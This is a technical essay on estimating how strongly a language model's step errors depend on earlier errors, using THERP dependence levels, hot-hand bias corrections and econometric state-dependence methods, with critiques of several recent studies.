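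Graders also have trouble recognising inherited errors, which Mukherjee and colleagues call accumulation errors. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on failed solutions to school mathematics problems. When the models saw the whole solution up to the step being graded, they labelled only 12% and 13% of accumulation errors correctly. When they first identified each step's premises and then saw only those, they reached 58% and 45%. For estimating d, which wrong label the graders choose matters more than how often they are wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues found that graders tend to call steps correct, and calling an inherited error correct does not distort the estimate, because neither label counts as a fresh error.

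The safest remedy is to use a task that an ordinary program can grade exactly. Where that is impossible, people have to check some of the grades. Zhao and colleagues used two graders from different model families, since related models may miss the same errors, and sent disagreements to human reviewers. They also discarded chains with repetitive loops or otherwise poor reasoning. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a study of dependence that did the same would lose some of the runs in which errors are most likely to cluster.

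Murugaboopathy and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a plain-text summary of its biases and had it grade again. The gap between its average grade and the experts' fell from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points. The summary changed how strictly the model graded but did not make it better at telling sound steps from unsound ones, so a correct average does not prove that the remaining mistakes are random.

Their method for studying how one type of sound step follows another is more useful here. They drew 1,000 pairs of neighbouring steps at random, had experts label both steps, and used the labels to correct the model's grades for all pairs. This cut the error of the estimates by nearly two thirds. The same design should suit an estimate of d, which also depends on neighbouring pairs. With p = 0.01, however, only about ten of 1,000 random pairs would begin with an error, so the experts would have to label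 many more pairs or concentrate on those the grader has flagged.

### Serval's ledger study

Step errors need careful labels even when grading is exact. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a 400-step ledger task and ran it with 20 random seeds. Each message contained one record with a four-character code, two integers and a random token. The model had to answer with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's own answers, right or wrong, stayed in its context.

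Serval scored three parts of each answer separately: the counter, the recognition of duplicates, and local processing (the code and the sum). In the plain version of the task, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Local processing failed in fewer than 1% of steps, with no clear trend. The rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

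That rise is not evidence of dependence, because codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps were harder to recognise and could occur only late in a run. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it called new codes duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. This could have come from the longer context or from the growing number of codes to remember, and the design does not separate the two.

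In other runs, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message, and the counter failed in all 20. On one of the two computers, the rate of first counter errors was 0.7% per step, yet 63% of all lines had a wrong counter. A researcher who compared each line with the true count would find very strong dependence between errors, although a single missed increment is enough to make every later count wrong.

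The study's original scoring added to the problem by giving each line only one label. The program checked for counter errors before local-processing errors, so once the counter was off, it labelled every later line a counter error, even if the sum was also wrong. On the same computer, this hid 22 of the 44 local-processing errors in the runs with irrelevant text, and 38 of 43 in the runs where Serval listed the codes already seen before each message.

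After an external review exposed the problem, Serval rescored every line component by component and recalculated all the results. Under the old labels, listing the codes had seemed to reduce local-processing errors (p-value 0.0002 on that computer). With the new labels, the p-value was 0.71, and Serval withdrew the finding. The old labels would also have invalidated any test of whether counter errors lead to wrong sums, because wrong sums went unrecorded once the counter failed.

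In a follow-up experiment, Serval raised the counter in the model's recorded answer by 10 at the first suitable step from step 100 onwards, then let the run continue to step 200. Between 16 and 20 steps after the change, the counter was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. In a second set of runs with the same seeds, Serval put a line giving the last valid count before each later message, and the counter was right again within one or two steps in all 20.

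The constant size of the error shows that the model carried a wrong value forward. If the planted error had made the model worse at counting, the later counts should have been wrong by varying amounts. Instead, each count in the window was one more than the one before, so the model was counting correctly from a wrong input. When the reminder supplied a correct input, the model counted from that. By the labelling rules above, these lines contain only inherited errors, so they add nothing to d.

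Serval leaves open how the model produces this behaviour. The model may add one to the previous value or just continue a visible pattern, and its instructions were to carry the count forward. The reminder appeared before every message and was always exact, because it came from the experimenter's program. Serval also reports a separate test with irrelevant text, in which the model received a single reminder after the first counter error. Of the 15 runs with such an error, five never returned to the true count, and four returned to it but later went wrong again.

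All the counter experiments used one small model in non-thinking mode, meaning it answered without first writing out any reasoning. Larger models, or the same model with reasoning switched on, may correct a wrong count. A counter that rises by one is also about the easiest value for a model to track. In the harder running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, models from the same family made frequent errors that nobody had planted.

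## Estimating the degree of dependence from recorded runs

Once every step has a label, the researcher can estimate d by counting and a subtraction. The researcher counts how many pairs of neighbouring steps in each run are of each kind: error then error, error then success, success then error, and success then success. A run of n steps contains n − 1 pairs. The last step of one run and the first step of the next do not form a pair.

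Here is a run of twelve steps, with R for right and W for wrong:

R R W W R R R R W R R R

The record contains 11 pairs of consecutive steps. Three begin with an error, and one of those also ends with an error, so the error rate after an error is 1/3. Eight begin with a success, and two of those end with an error, so the error rate after a success is 1/4. The difference is 0.083, but three errors are far too few for a usable estimate.

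A realistic study adds up the counts from many runs. Suppose a model completes 200 runs of 51 steps each, which gives 10,000 pairs.

| First step | Second step wrong | Second step right | Total | Error rate at second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 16 | 184 | 200 | 0.080 |
| Right | 186 | 9,614 | 9,800 | 0.019 |

The difference between the two rates gives d = 0.080 − 0.019 = 0.061, and the basic error probability p is 0.019/(1 − 0.061), or about 0.020.

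To convert d into a THERP level, the researcher can take the nearest of the five values. The halfway points between them are 0.025, 0.096, 0.32 and 0.75, so a d of 0.061 counts as low dependence. The unrounded value is still worth reporting.

The table also allows a quick check for counting mistakes. Within one run, the numbers of right-then-wrong and wrong-then-right pairs can differ by at most one, because one streak of errors must end before another can start. A larger gap means the count is wrong or unscorable steps have removed some pairs.

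### Ratio and difference in *The Deterministic Horizon*

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report both conditional error rates for language models. They study eight tasks in which a model must keep exact track of something that changes at every step. In the main task, the model gets a list of 8, 12 or 16 numbers and must reach a target order by swapping neighbours, writing down each swap and the resulting order. The other seven include modular arithmetic, tracing Python programs, and selected problems from existing benchmarks on software bugs, websites and database queries.

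The study covers twelve models from 2024 and 2025, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 5,000 swapping puzzles under each condition and 500 problems in the other tasks. Longer puzzles were much harder. GPT-4o solved 78% of the ten-swap puzzles and 34% of the thirty-swap puzzles.

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues report an error rate of 0.031 after a correct step and 0.089 after an error. They take the ratio of these rates, 2.87, as evidence that errors propagate forwards. The difference between the rates is 0.058, close to the 0.05 for THERP's low dependence level, and the rates imply an unconditional error probability p of about 0.033. At that value of p, THERP's low level would produce a ratio of 2.6, the moderate level 6.1 and the high level about 31.

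Dependence is therefore near the bottom of THERP's scale even though an error is nearly three times as likely after an error as after a success. The difference between these two probabilities is about six percentage points, so 100 errors would be directly followed by about six more errors than 100 successes would. The ratio can stay fixed while the difference changes greatly, and vice versa, as these calculated figures show.

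| Error rate after a success | Rate after an error, if the ratio is 2.87 | Resulting d | Rate after an error, if d is 0.058 | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0029 | 0.0019 | 0.059 | 59 |
| 0.031 | 0.089 | 0.058 | 0.089 | 2.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.358 | 1.19 |

The choice matters most when someone applies a result from one task to another. Suppose the same models move to an easier task, where they fail on only 1 in 1,000 steps that follow a success. They will fail on 0.29% of steps that follow an error if the ratio carries over, but on 5.9%, about 20 times as many, if d does. THERP's formulas assume that d carries over. A single pair of rates cannot test that assumption, which would take runs of the same model on tasks with different basic error rates.

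The appendix also does not name the models or tasks behind the two rates, or give the number of runs. It defines an error as a step that contains a state-tracking error, but does not specify whether the grader compared the model's order with the true order or with the order that follows from the model's previous line.

The 8.9% error rate after an error suggests that most of the counted errors are fresh ones. If the grader had compared every line with the true order, this rate would have been near 100% in the swapping puzzles, because making the same swap in two lists with different orders leaves them different. A model that has written a wrong order can therefore return to the true one only by making another mistake or correcting itself. Guo and colleagues also separate fresh errors from propagated ones in a worked example, where they mark one line as an error and the next, which swaps correctly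 from the wrong order, as "propagated".

This inference is weaker for some of the other tasks. In a Boolean circuit, for instance, a wrong input can still produce the right output without any correction, because "false and true" gives the same output as "false and false".

If the labels do record fresh errors, 0.058 is a usable estimate of how strongly errors cluster in this mixture of runs. It is not yet an estimate of causal dependence, because differences in difficulty between runs can also produce clustering. Guo and colleagues use the rates only as a diagnostic. They leave them out of their formula for error-free runs, which uses only the error rate after an unbroken series of correct steps.

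### Yang and Park's simulator study

Yang and Park estimate d in a different way, from people operating a simulated nuclear plant. Suppose that s participants each perform two actions, that the first action fails in w of those trials, and that both fail in m of them. The failure rate of the second action after a failure of the first is then m/w. THERP sets this rate equal to p + d(1 − p), and solving for d gives

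d = (m/w − p) / (1 − p).

If the result is negative, Yang and Park replace it with zero.

This estimator uses only the trials in which the first action failed, so p has to come from another source. The table of pairs also includes the trials in which the first action succeeded, and p is estimated from those. Yang and Park assume that dependence on earlier actions already affects every action in their experiment, so they see no way to get a dependence-free error rate from their own data. They instead use p = 0.001, the standard value for an action in the SPAR-H method.

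The data come from an Idaho National Laboratory programme in which 36 student operators and 36 professionals worked on simplified simulators. Yang and Park use the students' results, because the professionals rarely made mistakes on equipment this simple. They analyse one scenario, in which operators raise reactor power from 2% to 50%, and select 11 actions from its written procedure, each of which either failed at least once or could have contributed to the failure of the whole scenario. The published example contains eight pairs of actions, identified by their step numbers.

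| Pair of steps | Trials | Trials in which both failed | Failure rate of first action | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 15 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 15 | 2 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 15 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
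| 8.4 and 9.2 | 12 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Yang and Park conclude that dependence varies too widely between pairs for a single level to represent it. The estimates range from 0.20 to 1.00, but several features of the method bias them upwards.

The value of 0.1% for p looks far too low for these students, because the first actions in the table failed in 6% to 33% of trials. With p so close to zero, the estimator attributes nearly every joint failure to dependence, and d is almost equal to m/w.

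Steps 4.1 and 8.4 show how much this matters. Step 8.4 failed in a third of trials, according to the rows that list it as the first action. Replacing 0.001 with 0.33 in the formula lowers d from 0.53 to 0.30. However, 0.33 is an overall failure rate, so it includes any effect of step 4.1. Using the difference between the two conditional failure rates avoids this problem. Step 8.4 failed in 53% of the trials in which step 4.1 had failed and, from the same published rates, in about 27% of the others, which gives a d of 0.27. The original estimate indicates high dependence, but both corrected values are closer to moderate.

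Even the 0.27 figure is based on only two joint failures. If the two steps failed independently at these rates, 15 trials would produce about 1.25 joint failures on average, and two or more about 36% of the time. The evidence that the steps are dependent is therefore weak. The estimate of complete dependence between steps 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 is based on a single student, who failed both.

The selection of pairs raises the estimates further, because every pair in the example has at least one joint failure. If the first action failed w times, m/w therefore cannot be less than 1/w. No first action in the table failed more than about five times, so the smallest possible estimate is about 0.20, which is the estimate for the pair 8.4 and 8.7.1. The table could not have shown zero or low dependence, whatever the students' true behaviour.

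The two failure rates also come from different numbers of trials, although the estimator assumes that they come from the same trials. The rate of 0.25 for step 4.1 is impossible in 15 trials, where three failures give 0.20 and four give 0.27. It may come from four failures in 16 trials. If so, the correct figure for m/w is 2/3 or 2/4, depending on whether the missing trial was one of the failures.

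Finally, THERP's formulas concern successive tasks, and steps 4.1 and 8.4 are not neighbours. Six of the other selected actions come between them.

Yang and Park then use a regression on six yes-or-no factors to test which conditions predict a higher d. Pairs of actions in different areas of the display had a d about 0.26 lower than pairs in the same area, which fits THERP's emphasis on physical closeness. Differences in task type and error type also lowered d, by 0.40 and 0.22 respectively. A difference in cognitive activity raised it by 0.28, which they attribute to such pairs often forming one continuous job, like diagnosing a problem and then acting on it. Whether the two actions were on the same page of the procedure made no significant difference.

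The regression must include more than the eight published pairs, because fitting seven coefficients to eight pairs would leave one degree of freedom. Calculating from the reported p-values gives roughly 40 to 50 pairs. If the other estimates are as coarse as the published ones, the regression may partly reflect how often the first action happened to fail. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and list the assumed p and the small number of action pairs among its limitations.

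Their design is more useful for language models than their results are. They estimate a separate d for each pair of actions, whereas the table of pairs combines all positions in a run. A researcher who runs a model through the same procedure thousands of times can estimate each d without the shortage of data they had. The runs also provide the error rate after a success, so the researcher doesn't need to take p from another method.

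### How many errors an estimate needs

An estimate of d depends mainly on the pairs of steps that begin with an error. These are scarce when the model is reliable, so even a large number of steps can provide little data for estimating d. The next table gives the number of error-then-error pairs expected among 10,000 pairs, calculated from the THERP formulas.

| Basic error probability | Pairs beginning with an error | Zero dependence | Low | Moderate | High |
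|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 51 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 25 | 49 | 93 | 263 |

With p = 0.001 and low dependence, about 59% of data sets this size would contain no error followed by another error. The estimate of d would then be slightly below zero, which a careless reader could mistake for proof of independence. If none of 10 errors is followed by another, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, which is consistent with moderate dependence. If none of 100 is, the upper limit is about 3%.

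Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, analyse the same difference between two conditional rates in basketball, to test whether a player is more likely to score after scoring than after missing. They prove that if the shots are independent, the standard error of the difference is approximately 1/√n for a long sequence of n shots, whatever the player's success rate. For step errors, the error rate likewise cancels out, because rarer errors leave fewer pairs that begin with an error but also make the error rate after an error less variable.

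By that rule, 1,600 steps give a standard error of 0.025, so THERP's low level of 0.05 is two standard errors above zero. But the rule is an approximation for long sequences and works badly when there are few errors. With p = 0.01, 1,600 steps contain about 16 errors. A single pair of consecutive errors brings the estimate to 0.053, and a model with independent errors would produce at least one such pair about 15% of the time.

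Dependence also widens the uncertainty. For the example with 10,000 pairs, the rule gives a standard error of 0.010 if the steps are independent. If the true rates are the observed ones, 8.0% and 1.9%, the standard error is 0.019, and the 95% interval for d runs from 0.023 to 0.099. This interval would rule out both zero and moderate dependence.

### Resampling whole trajectories

This interval is valid only if the 10,000 pairs are independent of one another, and usually they are not, because neighbouring pairs share a step and all the pairs in a run share a task and a context.

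If one of the 200 runs contained 12 errors in a row, that run alone would account for 11 of the 16 error-then-error pairs. Excluding it would lower the error rate after an error from 8.0% to 2.7% and d from 0.061 to 0.008, so the apparent low dependence would come almost entirely from that run.

The bootstrap, a standard way to measure uncertainty by resampling the data, can take this into account if it resamples whole runs. The researcher draws 200 runs at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it. The researcher then adds up the four counts from the drawn runs, calculates d, and repeats all of this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting values of d.

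About 37% of these samples would omit the run with 12 errors in a row. Their values of d would be near 0.008, so the interval would reach down to about zero. Resampling individual pairs would treat that run's 50 pairs as unrelated. Nearly every sample would then contain several of its error-then-error pairs, and the interval would stay close to the misleading one above.

If no run contains an error-then-error pair, resampling can't create one, so the bootstrap interval will be far too narrow. The upper limits given above for 0 out of 10 and 0 out of 100 are a better guide in that case, although they too treat the errors as separate pieces of evidence.

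Trajectories may themselves be grouped. If a model makes 20 attempts at each of ten problems, the researcher should resample the problems and keep all 20 attempts at each one together. Some groups are harder to see. Guo and colleagues ran their tests three times with settings that should have made the output repeatable, but accuracy varied between runs about as much as it would with 600 independent puzzles, although they used 5,000. They attribute this to technical conditions on the servers, such as how the software batches requests, that affect many puzzles at once.

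The reported intervals for the two conditional error rates are hard to interpret. The interval is 0.028 to 0.034 after a correct step and 0.082 to 0.096 after an error. If both came from simple counts, their widths would imply about 12,800 pairs beginning with a correct step and 6,400 beginning with an error, a ratio of two to one. But over a long run, these error rates imply about 29 correct steps for every wrong one. The two intervals therefore can't both be simple sampling intervals from one set of runs, and they are a poor basis for judging how far 0.058 is from 0.05.

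### Why averaging short runs makes d too small

A researcher can combine runs by adding up the counts from all of them and calculating d once, or by calculating d separately for each run and averaging the results. The second method underestimates d, even with perfect labels and millions of runs.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, explain the bias with an example. Someone flips a fair coin three times, looks at each flip that comes right after a head, and records the share of those flips that are also heads. All eight possible sequences are equally likely.

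| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average share over the six sequences that have one is 5/12 rather than 1/2, even though the flips are independent. This happens because each sequence has the same weight in the average, however many flips it contributes. HHH contains two heads that follow a head, yet it counts no more than HTT, which has one tail that follows a head. Adding up the counts across sequences removes the problem, because the eight sequences contain eight flips after a head and four of them are heads, which gives exactly 1/2.

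The same thing happens with errors in a model's runs. Miller and Sanjurjo show that if a run of n independent steps contains k errors, the expected error rate after an error is

(k − 1) / (n − 1).

The first error of the pair has used up one of the k errors, so only k − 1 are left among the other n − 1 steps. After a success all k errors are still left, and the expected error rate is k/(n − 1). The difference is

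(k − 1)/(n − 1) − k/(n − 1) = −1/(n − 1).

The bias in d therefore depends on the length of the run but not on the error rate. For runs of 100 steps it is about −0.01, and a simulation by Ritzwoller and Romano gives the same figure. For runs of 20 steps it is −0.053, enough to cancel THERP's low dependence and make a model's slightly clustered errors look independent.

The bias is also large relative to small error rates. If a model fails independently on 1% of steps and runs have 20 steps, the average within-run error rate after an error is only 0.54%, calculated from Miller and Sanjurjo's formula for runs of any length.

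Miller and Sanjurjo prove that pooling the counts from all runs, which weights each run by its number of relevant pairs, leaves a smaller bias that disappears as the number of runs grows. Pooling is therefore the better default, although differences in difficulty between runs can raise the pooled estimate. A researcher who prefers separate estimates for this reason can correct each one with a method from Ritzwoller and Romano, which involves shuffling the order of the steps within the run many times, calculating d for each shuffled version, and subtracting the average from the original d. For neighbouring pairs, this amounts to adding 1/(n − 1). The share of shuffled versions with a d at least as large as the original is also the p-value for a test of the hypothesis that the steps are independent and equally hard.

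Correcting the bias can change a conclusion, but it can't make up for a shortage of data. A 1985 study of basketball shooting found no sign that players score in streaks, while Miller and Sanjurjo report that the corrected data show large streaks. Ritzwoller and Romano examined the same experiment and found consistent evidence of streaks in only one of its 26 players, who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. A study of language model errors can show whether its estimate depends heavily on one run by reporting how many runs contain an error-then-error pair, and d recalculated without the run that contains the most pairs.

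## Telling whether errors cause errors or share a cause

A model can produce a positive d even if none of its errors affects another. Suppose half of its runs are easy, with an error rate of 0.02 per step, and half are hard, with an error rate of 0.18. The steps within each run are independent. A researcher who pools the pairs of steps from all runs will find an error rate of 0.164 after an error and 0.093 after a success, so d is 0.071, which is above THERP's low level.

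The two rates differ because a step that follows an error is more likely to be in a hard run. Nine in ten errors come from hard runs, so the error rate at the step after an error is 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.164. Only 46% of correct steps come from hard runs, so the error rate after a correct step is lower, at 0.093.

For any mixture of equally long runs with independent steps, the pooled d is

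v = (variance of p across runs) / [p̄(1 − p̄)],

where p̄ is the average error rate. The chance that two neighbouring steps are both wrong is the average of p². Subtracting p̄² leaves the variance of p, which is therefore the covariance between neighbouring errors, and dividing by p̄(1 − p̄) turns it into a correlation. In the example, both rates lie 0.08 from the average of 0.1, so v is 0.0064/0.09, or 0.071. If a model always failed at half of its tasks and never at the other half, v would be 1, and the pooled counts would show complete dependence.

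Real dependence comes on top of this. If every run also has the same degree of dependence d within it, the pooled figure is

v + d(1 − v).

Low dependence within the runs of the example would give a pooled figure of 0.117, which is closer to THERP's moderate level.

The difference of 0.058 between the error rates that Guo and colleagues report could come from such a mixture. If three quarters of the runs had an error rate of 0.8% and the rest 10.8%, independent errors would produce a d of about 0.059. A spread of that size is plausible across the study's twelve models and eight tasks.

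### State dependence and heterogeneity

Econometricians have the same problem with employment records. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. In true state dependence, working changes a person's later chances of working, for example by teaching skills. In spurious state dependence, people differ in lasting, unmeasured ways that make some of them more likely to work in both years. The first corresponds to causal dependence between errors and the second to a common cause.

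Heckman illustrates the difference with people who each draw red or black balls from their own urn. If the urns differ and everyone puts the ball back, a person's past draws predict later ones without affecting them. If the urns start out identical but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn, the draws affect what follows. In a third version, someone replaces some of the balls in each urn at random after every draw, whatever its colour. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, although no draw affects later ones.

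The distinction makes a large difference in Heckman's data. Among 198 women aged 45 to 59, those who worked in one year between 1968 and 1970 worked in the next about 91% of the time, compared with 10% for those who had not. This gives a d of 0.80 (calculated from the published work histories), which is closest to THERP's complete dependence level. Using his model, Heckman still found an effect of past work in this age group. But he also found important unmeasured differences between the women, and methods that handled those differences badly greatly overstated the effect.

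Heckman credits Bates and Neyman, who studied accidents in 1951, with showing that a researcher needs each person's history to separate the two explanations. Earlier attempts had used only the number of accidents per person. The number of errors per run is likewise not enough for a language model. Heckman studied whether women worked, and he had to estimate the influence of the decades before his survey began. A language model is easier to study in this respect because its trajectory normally starts at the first step, so no earlier history is missing.

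### Methods for separating the two

The simplest remedy is to run the same task many times and compare steps only within that task. If the easy and hard runs in the first example were attempts at two different tasks, each task would give a d of zero. This works if all attempts at a task are equally hard, but they may differ because a model that starts with an awkward method can make every later step harder before it has made any error.

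Some steps may also be harder than others. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a ten-step procedure each fail in 30% of runs and the other eight steps each fail in 1%, all independently. Pooling the pairs gives a d of 0.075, even though every run attempts the same task. Estimating a separate error rate for each position avoids this. If the steps are independent, steps 5 and 6 should both fail in 9% of runs (30% × 30%). Adding the equivalent figures for all nine pairs of adjacent steps gives about 97 pairs of consecutive errors per 1,000 runs, and a count clearly above that would suggest dependence. This method assumes that each step is the same piece of work in every run, which is true of a fixed procedure such as a running total but rarely of free-form reasoning.

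One test shuffles the steps within each run. Miller and Sanjurjo also apply it to basketball players. Shuffling keeps each run's number of errors the same, so differences between runs cannot produce a false result. But the test treats all steps in a run as equally hard, and it would fail on the ten-step procedure because shuffling separates the two hard steps. Another test swaps the results for a given step between runs of the same task. This keeps the hard steps in place but mixes hard runs with easy ones, so differences between runs can produce a false result.

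A regression can estimate both influences together. In a random-effects model, the log-odds of an error at a given step are

a + b × (1 if the previous step was wrong, otherwise 0) + u,

where u is a number that belongs to the run and is higher for harder runs. The coefficient b measures dependence once the model has allowed for the difficulty of the run. The usual version assumes that u follows a normal distribution and stays constant throughout the run. Kaiser and Kongsted (2004), in *True versus spurious state dependence in firm performance*, used random-effects models alongside a fixed-effects method that makes fewer assumptions about such differences. They found robust evidence that exporting in one period made West German firms more likely to export in the next, and permanent differences between firms mattered less than earlier studies had suggested.

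Ordinary fixed-effects regression gives every run its own intercept, so it needs no assumption about the distribution of u, but it biases the estimate downwards in short runs. Miller and Sanjurjo relate this to the bias in short sequences of coin flips. Heckman explains that pooling the runs without separate intercepts biases the estimate upwards. If the runs differ only in a fixed level of difficulty, the two estimates give a rough range for the true value.

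The researcher can also check whether dependence fades with distance. The next table shows three cases with the same d for neighbouring steps. Each entry, calculated from the formulas, is the error rate a given number of steps after an error minus the rate the same number of steps after a success. In the last column, the correlation between the difficulty of two steps falls by a fifth with each further step between them.

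| Steps apart | Each error affects only the next step | Fixed differences between runs | Difficulty drifts within a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.071 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.071 | 0.010 |

A difference that levels off above zero suggests that some runs are harder than others, and that level estimates v. But a difference that fades doesn't prove causation, because it also fades when difficulty drifts, as with the urns with randomly replaced balls. Heckman found this kind of drift in the unmeasured influences on whether a woman worked, which had a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years. A lasting difference doesn't rule out causation either, since an old error may still be in the model's context.

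In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the distance check to biographies written by GPT-4o. Their program split each biography into small factual statements and checked them against Wikipedia and Google. The correlation between false statements was about 0.1 for neighbours and close to zero for statements further apart. They measured each statement against the average for its own biography, so obscure subjects could not inflate the correlation. With around 60 statements per biography, this lowers the correlation by only about 0.02.

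As a value of d, 0.1 lies between THERP's low and moderate levels. This dependence could still come from a common cause that affects only adjacent statements, since one mistake in a sentence can make two extracted statements false. However, the checking program agreed with human annotators on only 89% of statements. When fewer than one statement in ten is false, random checking mistakes could hide much of the true dependence.

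Zhao, Liu and colleagues also replaced the first sentence of each biography with a false version and let GPT-4o continue. The share of true statements fell by 14.1 percentage points in the first sentence but by only 0.5 in the second. Dividing the second drop by the first gives a d of about 0.04, though the 0.5-point drop could easily be due to chance.

They did find that accuracy fell with length, from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in those of about 500 words. They attribute most of this drop to a common cause, arguing that GPT-4o uses its most reliable facts first and then fills the remaining space with less certain ones. In their test, biographies covering two topics in 200 words each were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than texts spending 400 words on a single topic. The length of the preceding text made almost no difference to accuracy when the topic changed. Errors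 that accumulate near the end for this reason would look dependent after a shuffle, even though no error caused another.

### Chakrabarti's study of consecutive claims

In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), Chakrabarti argues that false claims cause more false claims and that this gets worse as models grow. The argument builds on the idea of snowballing from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). In Chakrabarti's explanation, a model picks each word at random from a list of weighted candidates, and the chain starts when it happens to pick an unsupported one.

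The main data are responses to open-ended factual prompts from LongFact++, which covers 401 topics. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote the responses without a separate reasoning stage. Claude, with access to web search, then split each response into factual claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti counted between 6,450 and 8,064 pairs of consecutive claims per model. A second count used only mixed responses, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim, to limit the influence of topics on which a model is almost always right or almost always wrong.

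The table gives the rate of unsupported claims after a supported claim and after an unsupported claim. Chakrabarti reports the rates and ratios, and each value of d is calculated as the difference between the two rates.

| Responses | Model | After supported | After unsupported | Ratio | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.21 |
| All | 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.93 | 0.40 |
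| All | 4B | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.42 |
| All | 8B | 0.23 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 0.6B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| Mixed | 1.7B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Mixed | 4B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| Mixed | 8B | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.21 |

These values of d are large. For the three bigger models, they are nearest to THERP's high level across all responses and to its moderate level in mixed ones. But they count errors that follow from earlier ones as well as new errors, because Claude checked each claim against the world, which is like comparing a running total with the true total. If a model places a scientist at the wrong university and then describes her work there, the later claims may be false only because the first one was. Claude may also have made clustered mistakes, such as by looking up the wrong person, and Chakrabarti lists a human check of the labels as future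 work.

Differences between topics probably account for a good part of the figure for all responses. In a separate analysis of LongFact++ answers, Chakrabarti fitted a random-effects model of how accuracy changes over a response. For Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation of the response effect was 1.2 on the log-odds scale. With about a third of claims unsupported, I calculate that this spread alone would produce a pooled d of roughly 0.21, half of the 0.42 in the table. The true contribution may be smaller, because Chakrabarti's model has no term for the previous claim, so its response effect can absorb some real dependence. The same calculation is unreliable for the smallest language model, because the pair counts imply that about 94% of its claims were unsupported, while Chakrabarti's analysis puts the figure at 63%.

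### Whether bigger models snowball faster

Chakrabarti's claim about model size is based on the ratio, which rises with each increase in size in both samples. But the difference, d, hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. At each of the three larger sizes, unsupported claims occur 40 to 42 percentage points more often directly after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio rises because larger models make fewer unsupported claims after supported ones, which reduces its denominator while d stays about the same.

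A third measure is the degree of dependence calculated by using the error rate after a supported claim as the basic error probability and assuming that only unsupported claims change the next rate. Across all responses, it even falls, from 0.81 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest. In mixed responses, it rises from 0.23 to 0.38 between the two smallest models and then falls to 0.30.

The claim about bigger models holds in this sample when measured by the ratio. But d, which determines the THERP level, does not justify assigning a higher level to the 8B model than to the 1.7B model.

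The same division affects Chakrabarti's other main result, that accuracy declines faster over a response in bigger models. The headline measure is the rise in the rate of unsupported claims from start to end, divided by the rate at the start. In a linear fit to short biographies, the rate rose by 24 percentage points for the 4B model and 22 for the 32B model. Relative to the starting rate, the rise was 43% for the 4B model and 110% for the 32B model.

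The trend in the ratio also depends on how the models choose words. Chakrabarti repeated the count on 32 prompts with each model always choosing its most probable next word. The ratio was 1.43 for the smallest model, 2.14 for the 4B model, 1.66 for the 8B model and 1.79 for the 14B model. With so few prompts, these differences may be noise. But three of the four models that can be compared had a higher ratio without random choice than with it. That doesn't fit well with the idea that unlucky random choices start the chain of errors, and a shared cause such as an unfamiliar topic would explain it at least as well.

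### What the restriction to mixed responses does

Restricting the count to mixed responses halves d for the larger models, and Chakrabarti treats the remainder as evidence that topic difficulty is not the cause. This restriction is a weaker control than it looks, because mixed responses can range from one unsupported claim in eight to seven in eight.

Suppose a model writes eight independent claims per response. Half the topics are familiar, and 20% of claims on them are unsupported. The other half are unfamiliar, and 80% of claims on them are unsupported. Across all responses, the rate of unsupported claims is 0.32 after a supported claim and 0.68 after an unsupported one, so d is 0.36. In responses that contain both supported and unsupported claims, the rates are 0.38 and 0.62, and d is 0.23. These rates are close to Chakrabarti's 0.39 and 0.60 for the 4B model, even though no claim in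 this example affects another.

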